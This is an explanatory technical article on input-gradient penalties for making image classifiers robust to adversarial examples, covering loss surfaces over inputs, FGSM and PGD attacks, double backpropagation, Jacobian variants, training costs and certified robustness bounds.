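# Input-gradient penalties for robust classifiers, and the idea that training samples should sit at local minima of the loss

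## What does it mean for a training sample to sit at a local minimum of the loss?

A gradient penalty is a term added to the training objective of a neural-network classifier. It grows with the input gradient, the rate at which the classifier's loss changes as its input changes, so training favours classifiers whose loss changes little when the input changes slightly. Researchers use it mainly to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer.

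In the informal picture that accompanies the method, the loss is a landscape over all possible inputs, and every training sample sits at the bottom of a hole, where a small change to the sample cannot raise the loss much. The same loss defines two different landscapes, so one has to know which of them the picture shows before judging it.

### One loss, two surfaces

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, its pixel values) and computes a score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss, L(x, y; w), measures how badly a network with weights w does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. A network that gives the correct class probability 1 has a loss of zero. With two classes, the network misclassifies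 x when the probability of the correct class is below one half, which means the loss is above log 2, or about 0.69.

Training changes the weights while the samples and their labels stay fixed. The average loss as a function of the weights is called the loss surface over weights, and gradient descent moves down this surface. Each point on it represents an entire network. In machine learning, "local minimum" usually means a low point on this surface, and a popular hypothesis is that networks at wide, flat minima do well on new data.

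The minimum in question is on the loss surface over inputs, which shows how the loss changes as the input varies while the trained network's weights and the label stay fixed. Each point on this surface corresponds to an image, most of them just static, and a training sample is one of these points. Ordinary training keeps the inputs fixed and reshapes the surface with each weight update. Its objective depends only on the loss at the training samples, not on the slope there or the loss at nearby inputs.

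Flatness on the two surfaces has different benefits. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi Supervised Learning* (2019) associates smoothness over inputs with insensitivity to irrelevant variation in the data, and smoothness over weights with better generalisation. A network can have one without the other. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two copies of a ResNet, a common image-recognition architecture, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One copy was trained normally and the other was trained against attacks. Both reached roughly 90% accuracy on clean images. Under an attack that could shift each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the normally trained network and 44.71% for the other.

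Yu and colleagues drew these high-dimensional surfaces by starting from one point, choosing two directions, and computing the loss over a grid of steps along them. Over weights, the ordinary and robust networks both lay in wide, flat basins with no obvious difference. Over inputs, the ordinary network's surface had a deep, sharp bottom, with the original image in a very small valley, while the robust network's image lay in a wide, flat area. In their abstract, they go further and claim that the weight surface has no obvious relationship to generalisation. One pair of networks and some two-dimensional slices seem weak evidence for that claim, but they do show that two networks can have similar loss surfaces over weights and very different ones over inputs.

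### Small changes, and how attackers choose them

The input gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each coordinate of the input. For an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, it has 784 entries. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, can also compute the input gradient.

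Calling a change v "small" requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The perturbation radius ε is the largest size the attacker's change may have. An adversarial example for a correctly classified input x is an input x + v that the classifier gets wrong, where v is no larger than ε in the chosen norm.

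The choice of norm is partly convention. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify ℓ∞ on the grounds that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that precision. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, find this reasonable but arbitrary. Changing one corner pixel by ε has the same ℓ∞ size as changing every pixel by ε, although the two changes look very different to a person.

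Close to x, the surface is nearly a tilted plane, which gives the approximation behind the whole subject:

L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL(x) · v

The last term multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's gradient entry and sums the results. An attacker who wants the largest rise under an ℓ∞ limit moves every pixel by the full ε, up where the entry is positive and down where it is negative. The predicted rise is then ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best change points along the gradient, and the predicted rise is ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. In each case, the gradient is measured in the dual of the norm that limits the attacker.

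Many small gradient entries can add up to a large change in the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.25, and each of the 784 entries has size 0.02. Each pixel contributes only 0.005, but if every pixel changes in the direction that raises the loss, the predicted rise is 3.92, far past the loss of 0.69 at which a two-class network changes its answer. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and a typical change of the same ℓ∞ size would move the loss by about 0.14, as often down as up. Classifiers can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a chosen change of the same size.

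Goodfellow and colleagues thought that this adding-up, together with networks that behave almost linearly, was the main cause of adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin dispute that high dimension is a cause, because in a linear model the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of disturbance to signal stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits to 200 by 200 pixels, the adversarial changes looked no different. The formula for the predicted rise does not depend on which explanation is correct.

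The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, it made a maxout network (an older type of neural network) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the input back within ε of the original whenever a step takes it too far. It usually finds a higher loss than a single step does because it can adjust its direction as the gradient changes.

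AutoAttack is a standard test suite of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that needs only the classifier's output scores. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

At every step, adversarial training attacks the training samples and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. The goal is to find weights w that minimise the average, over the training samples, of the largest L(x + v, y; w) for any v within radius ε. In practice, the attack only approximates that largest value.

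Adversarial training with FGSM cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size, a shift of plus or minus ε on each pixel, still gave an error of 86.2% on FGSM examples. In *Generalization Ramblings*, a blog post translated from Chinese, 苏剑林 (Su Jianlin, 2020) works out why. When the loss is averaged over zero-mean noise, the gradient term vanishes, and the noise adds, to second order, half its variance times the sum of the loss's second derivatives. Noise training therefore does not directly penalize the gradient, which FGSM exploits.

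The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right and zero on the decision boundary. Ignoring ties, an adversarial example exists within ε exactly when some allowed change makes the margin negative. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and radius, such as the 44.71% of Yu and colleagues' second network. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that a better one would find, so measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true figure but not lower.

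### The picture of holes

In an earlier post on the same blog, *A Brief Discussion on Adversarial Training*, 苏剑林 (2020) compares classification into n classes to digging n holes and putting the samples of each class into the same hole. A gradient penalty adds the stricter demand that each sample lie at the very bottom, in a "hole within a hole". The bottom is the most stable place in the hole, so a disturbed sample stays near it and is unlikely to jump out, which would usually mean a classification error. The bottom is also a local minimum, where the gradient is zero, so 苏剑林 concludes that training should make the norm of the input gradient as small as possible.

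Imagine two clusters of dots on a sheet of paper, where the left cluster is photographs of cats, the right cluster is photographs of dogs, and the loss is the height above the page. If the loss is flat around one of the cats, then ∇ₓL · v is close to zero for every direction v, and a small nudge barely changes the loss. If the loss was also low to begin with, the network still classifies the nudged photograph as a cat. When this holds for every dot, both clusters keep their labels under small nudges, and the decision boundary lies in the gap between them, where the loss is high. The gradient penalty is meant to produce this flatness by penalizing any slope at the samples during training.

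The drawing merges two loss surfaces. A loss surface over inputs needs a fixed label. With the label "cat", the loss is low over the cats and high over the dogs, and with the label "dog" the reverse is true. Plotting the loss for whichever class the network predicts at each point gives a single surface that is low inside both clusters and rises to a ridge of height 0.69 along the boundary. The drawing is fair, but an attacker tries to increase the loss for the true label, which keeps rising past the boundary.

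A deep network can at least have holes of this kind. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a shallow linear model cannot be constant near each training point while giving different outputs at different training points, but a network with enough hidden units can represent such a function. Their logistic regression, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM versions at ε = 0.25. A deep network may still not learn a function that is flat around each sample, and standard training does not explicitly require it.

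The stability argument was first applied to generative adversarial networks (GANs), and it suits them better than it suits classifiers. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce realistic samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *GAN from an Energy Perspective (1)* (苏剑林, 2019) treats the discriminator as an energy surface, with real samples at the bottoms of pits and generated samples partway up the sides. Training the generator moves its samples downhill towards the real ones. A penalty on the gradient at the real samples serves to make those the points where generated samples come to rest.

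An attacker chooses where the altered input ends up, and no force moves it back to the minimum. The physical sense of "stable", in which a disturbed object returns to its original position, therefore does not apply. The argument depends only on how far the loss can rise within radius ε of the sample.

The experiments in 苏剑林's post on adversarial training do not settle that question, because they measure ordinary accuracy, not accuracy under attack. They applied the penalty to the word vectors of BERT, a language model, while fine-tuning it on two Chinese text-classification tasks. Accuracy rose from 60.29% to 62.31% on one task and from 56.58% to 57.81% on the other, close to the gains from adversarial training with a single gradient step. The baselines came from a public leaderboard, and according to the post, the random seed alone can shift BERT results by several points. The results suggest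 that the penalty is a usable regulariser for text.

### Pockets and holes in the opposite sense

Other authors use the same words to mean nearly the opposite. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, whose 2013 paper introduced adversarial examples, suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely rare and yet lie near virtually every test image, much as rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin quote this analogy and illustrate it with a toy classifier that should label each number by its sign. It outputs "+" for positive irrational and negative rational numbers, and "−" for all others. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier scores perfectly on any random test set, but there are misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to every test point.

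These are the low-probability "pockets" described in the literature, tiny regions of misclassified inputs next to correctly classified ones. A pocket is a spike in the loss surface for the true label. Tanay and Griffin doubt that real networks have any mechanism for making such pockets. They propose instead that an ordinary decision boundary can lie close to the data because it tilts in directions in which the data hardly vary.

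In *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*, Gebhart and Schrater (2019) describe holes inside the network, which they treat as a graph whose edges are weighted by the strength of the signal an input sends through them. A hole arises where the activations of one layer cancel out at a neuron in the next, so that information about the input is lost and the network becomes insensitive to some changes in the input. They argue that adversarial examples exploit this insensitivity, so a network would be better off with fewer holes of this kind.

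Yu and colleagues plot the margin instead of the loss for most of their paper, and call the result the decision surface. Higher is better on that surface, the opposite of a loss surface, so samples sit on a "wide and flat plateau" in their robust networks and on sharp peaks in their ordinary networks. Flipping the surface upside down roughly gives the holes picture, with wide holes for the robust networks and narrow ones for the ordinary networks. From here on, "hole" means a region of low loss around a sample on the loss surface over inputs, with the sample at its lowest point.

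### Three claims inside one picture

The idea that a training sample sits at a local minimum of the loss and is robust to small perturbations there combines three claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

One of the three is that the gradient at the sample is small. This concerns a single point on the loss surface, and one pass of backpropagation can check it. It is the only one that a gradient penalty acts on directly.

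Another meaning is that the sample is a local minimum, so no input in its immediate neighbourhood has a lower loss. On a smooth surface, the gradient is zero at a minimum, but it is also zero at maxima and saddle points. For an MNIST digit to be a minimum, the surface must not bend downwards in any direction of a 784-dimensional space. Many networks also have creases in their loss surfaces, and a minimum can lie in a crease with a steep slope on either side, like the point of a V. If a sample is not a local minimum, some nearby input has a lower loss, but this doesn't help an attacker, who wants to raise the loss.

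A defender wants the minimum to be wide, meaning that the loss stays too low for a wrong answer under every change within radius ε. Because this property covers a whole region, checking it requires either a search with a strong attack or a mathematical bound. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) derives such a bound from the loss and its gradient at the sample, but the bound also requires a limit on the error of the first-order approximation.

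A sample can sit at a local minimum of the loss and still be easy to attack, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let t be the signed distance from the sample and let the loss be 0.1 + 500t². The gradient at the sample is zero and the sample is at a minimum, yet the loss passes 0.69 at a distance of about 0.034. If the loss is instead 0.1 + 0.2t, the sample is not at a minimum, but the loss is still only 0.15 at a distance of 0.25. The ordinary network in Yu and colleagues' comparison resembles the first case, at least in the slice they drew. Its image was already in a very small valley, and the network classified nothing correctly under attack.

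苏剑林 argues that a stable sample sits at a local minimum of the loss, and that the gradient there is therefore zero. A gradient penalty has to rely on the reverse inference. It makes the gradient small at the samples, and a wide local minimum would have to follow from that.

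## How is the gradient penalty computed and trained?

To make the gradient small at the samples, training adds one term to the loss and minimises the sum:

average over the training samples of [ L(x, y; w) + λ ‖∇ₓL(x, y; w)‖² ]

The coefficient λ weights the gradient penalty relative to the loss. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. When λ is very large, the network that minimizes the total ignores its input, because a constant function has zero gradient everywhere. Some researchers penalise the norm itself instead of its square. Squaring puts more weight on the samples with the largest gradients. Halving a gradient of norm 10 lowers the squared penalty by 75, while halving a gradient of norm 1 lowers it by only 0.75. With the plain norm, the reductions are 5 and 0.5.

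*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, by Finlay and Oberman, derives the plain and squared penalties from different assumptions about the attacker. If the attacker can change the input by at most ε, the penalty is the plain gradient norm multiplied by λ = ε, which equals the predicted rise in the loss. If the attacker can instead make a change v of any size, but maximizes the rise in loss minus ‖v‖²/(2δ), the penalty uses the squared norm. When the loss is linear around the input, the best change has length δ‖∇ₓL‖ and the net gain is δ‖∇ₓL‖²/2. Finlay and Oberman prefer the squared version because a hard limit can miss an adversarial example that lies just outside it.

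### From character recognition to adversarial examples

The penalty is much older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) introduced it as double backpropagation in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*. To help a network recognise characters it had not seen in training, they minimised the change in its output due to small changes in the input. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2018), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, report that slow hardware and a lack of software for symbolic differentiation limited those tests to networks with two hidden layers. They add that others have rediscovered the idea several times since, and that they did too.

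*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives the gradient penalty from adversarial training, which minimizes the largest loss within a given radius of each sample. That maximum is hard to find, so the paper replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the sample. The maximum of this approximation within the radius is exactly the loss at the sample plus the radius times the dual norm of the input gradient.

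Lyu and colleagues avoided computing this penalty explicitly by adding to each training sample the perturbation that most increases the linearized loss, then training on the actual loss at that point. This roughly doubled the computation needed for training. With an ℓ∞ limit, this is the FGSM perturbation. Training on FGSM examples is therefore equivalent, to first order, to training with an ℓ1 gradient penalty, and the two differ only where the loss surface curves.

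Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, returned to the explicit penalty, which they credited to Drucker and Le Cun. They replaced the original quadratic loss with cross-entropy and penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. An earlier paper had mentioned double backpropagation as a possible defence, but to their knowledge nobody had analysed how well it worked.

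### Choosing the norm

A two-pixel example shows how the choice of norm affects the predicted rise in the loss. Suppose the input gradient is (3, −4) and the attacker's radius is 0.1. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker's best change is (0.06, −0.08). The predicted rise is 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5, which is the radius times the gradient's ℓ2 norm, 5. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best change is (0.1, −0.1), and the predicted rise is 0.7, the radius times the ℓ1 norm, 7. Under a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker would change only the second pixel, for a predicted rise of 0.4.

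The gradient (5, 0) also has an ℓ2 norm of 5, so an ℓ2 penalty penalizes it and the previous gradient equally. But an ℓ∞ attacker gains only 0.5 from this gradient, compared with 0.7 from the previous one. This gap can grow with the number of pixels, because the ℓ1 norm can exceed the ℓ2 norm by a factor of up to the square root of the dimension, which is 1.4 for two pixels and 28 for an MNIST digit. A network's gradient can therefore have a small ℓ2 norm and still allow an ℓ∞ attacker a large gain.

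Lyu and colleagues nevertheless preferred the ℓ2 norm because they found it unnatural for a penalty to treat some directions differently from others, as ℓ1 does. But an ℓ∞ limit on the attack also treats directions differently, so this seems to be a reason to use the ℓ1 norm against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman matched the penalty to the attack, using the squared ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and the squared ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks.

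### Double backpropagation, step by step

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the whole objective with respect to the weights. The penalty already contains a derivative, so training has to differentiate twice:

1. The forward pass computes the class scores for a sample and, from them, the loss.
2. The first backward pass goes from the loss back to the input and gives the input gradient g = ∇ₓL. The software keeps a record of every operation in this pass, which ordinary training would not need.
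3. The program squares the entries of g, adds them up, multiplies by λ and adds the result to the loss.
4. The second backward pass differentiates this total with respect to the weights, going back through the operations of steps 1 to 3, and the optimiser updates the weights.

The second backward pass computes how the input gradient g changes with the weights. In principle, this requires a matrix M of second derivatives, with one row per pixel and one column per weight. The derivative of ‖g‖² with respect to the weights is then 2Mᵀg. For the small MNIST network that Varga and colleagues used, which has 61,706 weights, M would have about 48 million entries.

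M is one block of the full Hessian over inputs and weights, but training requires only the product Mᵀg, which can be computed without building M. The product is the derivative, with respect to the weights, of the slope of the loss along g, with g held fixed. This slope is a single number, so backpropagation can differentiate it with respect to all the weights in one pass, however many there are.

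The exact penalty measures only the slope of the loss at the sample. Its calculation does not use the block of the Hessian that describes curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes with the image.

### Replacing the second derivative with a second look at the loss

Finlay and Oberman found double backpropagation too slow for large networks and proposed a substitute. The slope of a hill can be estimated by taking a short step uphill and measuring the climb, and their penalty does this with the loss:

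‖∇ₓL(x)‖² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

Here d is the input gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm, so it is a unit vector in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and h is a small step, 0.01 in the experiments. The algorithm finds d with one backward pass. It then treats d as a constant, evaluates the loss at x and at x + hd, and runs one ordinary backward pass to get the derivative with respect to the weights. If the input gradient is zero, the algorithm sets d to zero.

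The direction d depends on the weights, but treating it as a constant introduces no error to first order. Because d has fixed length, any small change in it is at right angles to d. The change is therefore also at right angles to the gradient, which d lies along, so the slope along d stays the same. For an ℓ1 penalty, Finlay and Oberman set d to the signs of the gradient entries divided by √N, where N is the number of pixels. As written, the formula then gives the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N, so their λ may need rescaling in another implementation.

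They report that finite differences made training about 10% faster on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a network with the penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without it.

The approximation also has an error, which Finlay and Oberman see as an advantage. Where the loss is smooth, the estimated slope is roughly the gradient norm plus h/2 times the curvature along d. The penalty therefore increases when the loss rises steeply near a sample, even if the slope at the sample itself is small. In the narrow valley from the previous section, with loss 0.1 + 500t², a sample at t = 0.0001 is almost at the bottom. The slope there is 0.1, so the exact squared penalty is 0.01. A step of 0.01 uphill raises the loss by 0.051, which makes the estimated slope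 5.1 and the penalty 26.

At an exact local minimum, however, d is zero, so the finite-difference penalty is zero too. Downward curvature along d also lowers the penalty. The penalty measures the change in loss in only one direction and over a short distance. For 32-by-32 colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of ℓ2 length 0.01 changes a typical pixel value by about a twentieth of one level on the 0–255 scale. An ℓ∞ attack that may change every pixel value by 8 levels can move the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74.

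Finlay and Oberman measured a much smaller linearisation error, the most by which the loss can exceed its straight-line prediction, in their penalised networks. They didn't measure it in a network trained with the exact penalty, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the finite step. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used exact double backpropagation, which has no error from a finite step, and their network also had far lower curvature at the samples than an ordinarily trained one. The finite step probably helps, but it can't be the only reason the loss curves less around the samples in penalised networks.

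### Loss gradient or Jacobian?

Besides the loss, training can also flatten the logits, which are the class scores that go into the softmax. The logit Jacobian, J, contains the rate at which each logit changes with each pixel, with one row per class and one column per pixel. A simple identity connects J to the input gradient.

Write z for the logits, p for the predicted probabilities and y for the label as a list that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Cross-entropy is then minus the correct class's logit plus log Σₖ exp(zₖ). The derivative of the second part with respect to zₖ is pₖ, and the first part contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. So the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, and the chain rule gives

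∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

The input gradient is a sum of the rows of the Jacobian J, weighted by the network's errors. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first class is correct. The error vector is (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If the probabilities become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it shrinks to (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01). With the same Jacobian, the input gradient is 25 times smaller and the squared penalty 625 times smaller, although the logits respond to each pixel as they did before.

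Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network more confident instead of flatter. Take a two-class model with a single input x and a single positive weight w, in which the correct class has probability 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). The decision boundary is at x = 0 for any w. For a sample at x = 1, raising w from 2 to 5 cuts the squared input gradient from about 0.057 to about 0.0011, a factor of 50. The sample is still the same distance from the boundary, and the logit is two and a half times steeper.

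Lyu and colleagues derived the same identity and considered the fading a merit, because it avoids over-regularising samples that the network already handles well. Varga and colleagues consider it a defect because it makes λ hard to tune. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, describe a similar weakness in the original version with a quadratic loss, where the penalty has little effect once the network classifies well unless λ is large. For a defender, Varga and colleagues' view seems closer to the truth, because confident samples are not always far from the boundary. In the one-input model, confidence can rise without any change in distance.

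The alternatives differ in where they measure the slope. One is to penalise the squared Frobenius norm of J, the sum of its squared entries. This penalty does not fade, but computing it with current software takes a separate backward pass for each row, so the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. Penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities takes as much computation, and that penalty does fade, because the softmax flattens out as one probability approaches 1.

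Varga and colleagues' own method avoids both problems by penalising the squared norm of Jᵀr, where r is a random vector with one normally distributed entry per class. Computing Jᵀr takes a single backward pass, because it is the input gradient of one number, the sum of the logits weighted by r. Averaged over many draws of r, ‖Jᵀr‖² equals the squared Frobenius norm of J. The loss gradient also projects J, but always onto the error vector. The random projection doesn't need labels, so it can use unlabelled images.

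They compared the variants on clean test accuracy, using only 200 training images per class and averaging over ten runs. The MNIST results were:

| Penalty on | Fades as confidence grows? | Backward passes to the input | Accuracy on small MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (baseline) | – | 0 | 97.39% |
| loss gradient | yes | 1 | 97.89% |
| probability Jacobian | yes | one per class | 97.63% |
| logit Jacobian | no | one per class | 97.76% |
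| random projection of the logit Jacobian | no | 1 | 97.79% |

The penalties differ little on MNIST, where the loss gradient does best. On CIFAR-10 with the same reduction, the random projection scored 59.24% and the loss gradient 57.45%, against 55.63% for the baseline. On CIFAR-100, the loss gradient scored 48.72%, below the baseline's 49.56%. Varga and colleagues say that the penalty reduced generalisation there, but the standard deviation over runs was nearly 3 points, so the drop could easily be noise. All of these figures are for unaltered images, and the ranking may not hold under attack.

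Some methods avoid the fading with less computation. Ross and Doshi-Velez describe a version that replaces the true label with equal probabilities for all K classes before taking the gradient. This changes p − y in the identity above to p − 1/K, which stays large when the network is confident. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* gives an efficient implementation of the Jacobian penalty and reports that the penalty widens classification margins.

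Seck and colleagues propose penalising the sum of the ℓ1 norms of the gradients of all the outputs. When they combined this penalty with adversarial training, they ran short of computing time and penalised the gradient of the sum of the outputs instead. This shortcut can discard too much, because opposite slopes cancel in the sum. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, which always add up to one, the substitute penalty is zero for every network.

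### Penalising each layer separately

The Jacobian of a network with a single linear layer is its weight matrix, so the Frobenius penalty on the logits is weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights. In a deeper network, the Jacobian is a product of matrices, one per layer, and penalising each layer separately avoids double backpropagation. Varga and colleagues note that researchers used layer-wise penalties to save computation before 2018.

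*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) tests a recent version that penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of each layer's own Jacobian, averaged over the layers. To compute a layer's squared norm, it multiplies the squared slope of each unit's activation function by the squared length of that unit's row of incoming weights, then sums these products over the units. All of these quantities are available during a forward pass. Martnishn used the same λ, about 0.003, in every experiment.

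The study covers 960 training runs on eight datasets, with four activation functions and six choices of regulariser. Mean accuracy was 76.70% with the layer-wise penalty, 76.36% with an ordinary input-gradient penalty and 76.27% with neither. The layer-wise penalty's lead over the input-gradient penalty is statistically significant but only a third of a percentage point. All the networks were small, with two or three hidden layers, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

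Martnishn argues that an input-gradient penalty can fail to penalise layers that amplify a signal if later layers damp it. This may matter for generalisation, but it matters less against an attacker who can only change the input, because the attack's effect depends on the response of the whole network. Small layer Jacobians guarantee a small overall Jacobian, but the overall Jacobian can be small even if some layer Jacobians are large, so the layer-wise penalty may rule out networks that would have been robust.

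### Cost and settings

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compare training methods by counting passes through the network per batch. Ordinary training takes two passes, one forward and one backward. Adversarial training with three PGD steps takes eight, because each attack step adds two. The gradient penalty takes five. Their timings closely match these counts. On eight graphics cards, an image-recognition network called a Swin Transformer took 0.75 seconds per batch with ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training. The comparison depends on the number of attack steps. On CIFAR-10, training with Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty took about 5 hours, compared with 11 to 12 for seven-step adversarial training and 2 for an undefended network.

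Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also show that double backpropagation now runs on large networks, which Finlay and Oberman had thought impractical in 2019. They trained on ImageNet with this objective:

0.8 × L + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attacker's radius ε is 4/255. The program divides pixel values by a standard deviation σ of 0.225 before they enter the network, so ε/σ is the radius in the network's input units. The gradient norm times ε/σ is therefore the predicted worst-case rise in the loss, and the objective weights this rise 1.5 times as heavily as the loss itself.

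Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the penalty's weight gradually from zero over the first five of 100 epochs (passes through the training data). At full weight, the penalty would have started at dozens of times the size of the loss or more, and its size changes drastically early in training. It starts so large because they began with an ordinarily trained network, and such networks have very steep loss surfaces. They measured an average ℓ1 gradient norm of 3,892 for one such Swin Transformer, compared with 37 for an adversarially trained one.

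They also found that they needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Performance collapsed with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate. They call their warm-up learning rate of 0.00001 relatively small, but it is ten times the rate in the adversarial-training recipe they adapted. Their main learning rate was half that recipe's.

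Whether training works can depend on the network's activation function. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero and is constant everywhere else. The second backward pass therefore carries no information about how the slope would change if a unit switched on or off. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty, accuracy on clean images ended at 16.94% with ReLU and 60.34% with GeLU, a smooth alternative. With adversarial training, both versions reached about 59%. Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks without such a drop in accuracy, perhaps because a finite step can cross the point where a unit switches, or because their penalty was weaker.

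Values of λ don't carry over from one paper to another, because the right value depends on the norm, whether the norm is squared, whether the program averages or sums over a batch, and the units of the input. For the same network, if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the gradient is 255 times smaller and the squared penalty about 65,000 times smaller. On their reduced MNIST set, Varga and colleagues saw accuracy rise with λ up to about 20 and then collapse. Seck and colleagues used a different penalty on the full MNIST set and raised λ to 50 with no visible loss of clean accuracy.

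In practice, people try several values of λ and decide how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the λ with the best accuracy on FGSM examples made for other networks, provided that accuracy on normal validation images stayed at 97% or more of its usual level. Clean accuracy can fall quickly as λ grows. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results with the squared ℓ2 penalty, the error on clean images rose from 4.36% for the undefended network to 8.03% at λ = 0.1 and 20.31% at λ = 1.

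## How much robustness does a small input gradient guarantee?

A small input gradient alone does not guarantee robustness at any fixed radius, because the loss can rise steeply just beyond the sample. A guarantee must also account for how much the loss must rise before the classifier gives a wrong answer, and how far the nearby loss can deviate from its linear approximation. Finlay and Oberman, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, combine these quantities into lower bounds on the smallest change an attacker needs.

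### The Lipschitz bound and the ω bound

Cross-entropy is awkward for this purpose because, with more than two classes, no single value separates right answers from wrong ones. Below log 2, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the answer must be right. Above the logarithm of the number of classes, the answer must be wrong. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, a loss between 0.69 and 6.91 can go with either. Finlay and Oberman therefore use a loss whose sign settles the matter:

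ℓ(x) = highest output for any wrong class − output for the correct class

The loss ℓ is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative when the network classifies the input correctly. The loss gap is the amount by which ℓ must rise to reach zero. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.85 and the best wrong class 0.05, then ℓ is −0.8 and the gap is 0.8.

The simpler bound uses the Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest slope that the loss has anywhere in the input space, measured in the dual norm. A change v can raise the loss by at most L‖v‖, so a change that produces a wrong answer must satisfy

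‖v‖ ≥ gap / L

This bound is very cautious because the steepest place may be far from any image. In Finlay and Oberman's ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient averaged 3.05 but reached 122.34. The outputs are probabilities, so the gap is at most 1 and the bound guarantees a radius of at most about 1/122, or 0.008. Their attacks needed an average ℓ2 distance of 0.12 to succeed.

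The other bound uses the gradient at the sample itself, together with the linearisation error:

ω(ε) = the largest value of ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x) · v for any v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

Finlay and Oberman also take the maximum over all inputs x, which gives one number for the whole network. A guarantee for a single sample needs only the value at that sample, which is never larger. The term ∇ℓ(x) · v is at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖∇ℓ(x)‖\*, so the loss within radius ε can rise by at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + ω(ε). Ignoring ties, no change within ε can succeed if this is no more than the gap. Rearranged, the condition is

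(gap − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* ≥ ε

### Three conditions that together suffice

The ω bound is easiest to satisfy when the loss gap is large and both the gradient and ω(ε) are small. Ordinary training tends to widen the gap, and the gradient penalty shrinks the gradient. The exact penalty has no term for ω(ε), although finite differences control ω(ε) indirectly.

Consider an invented sample with a gap of 0.8, a gradient norm of 2 and a linearisation error of 0.3 at radius 0.1. The left side of the condition is (0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.25, which exceeds 0.1, so the sample has a certificate, a proof that no change within radius 0.1 can succeed. The certificate does not extend to radius 0.25, because the linearisation error there, ω(0.25), may be much larger than 0.3.

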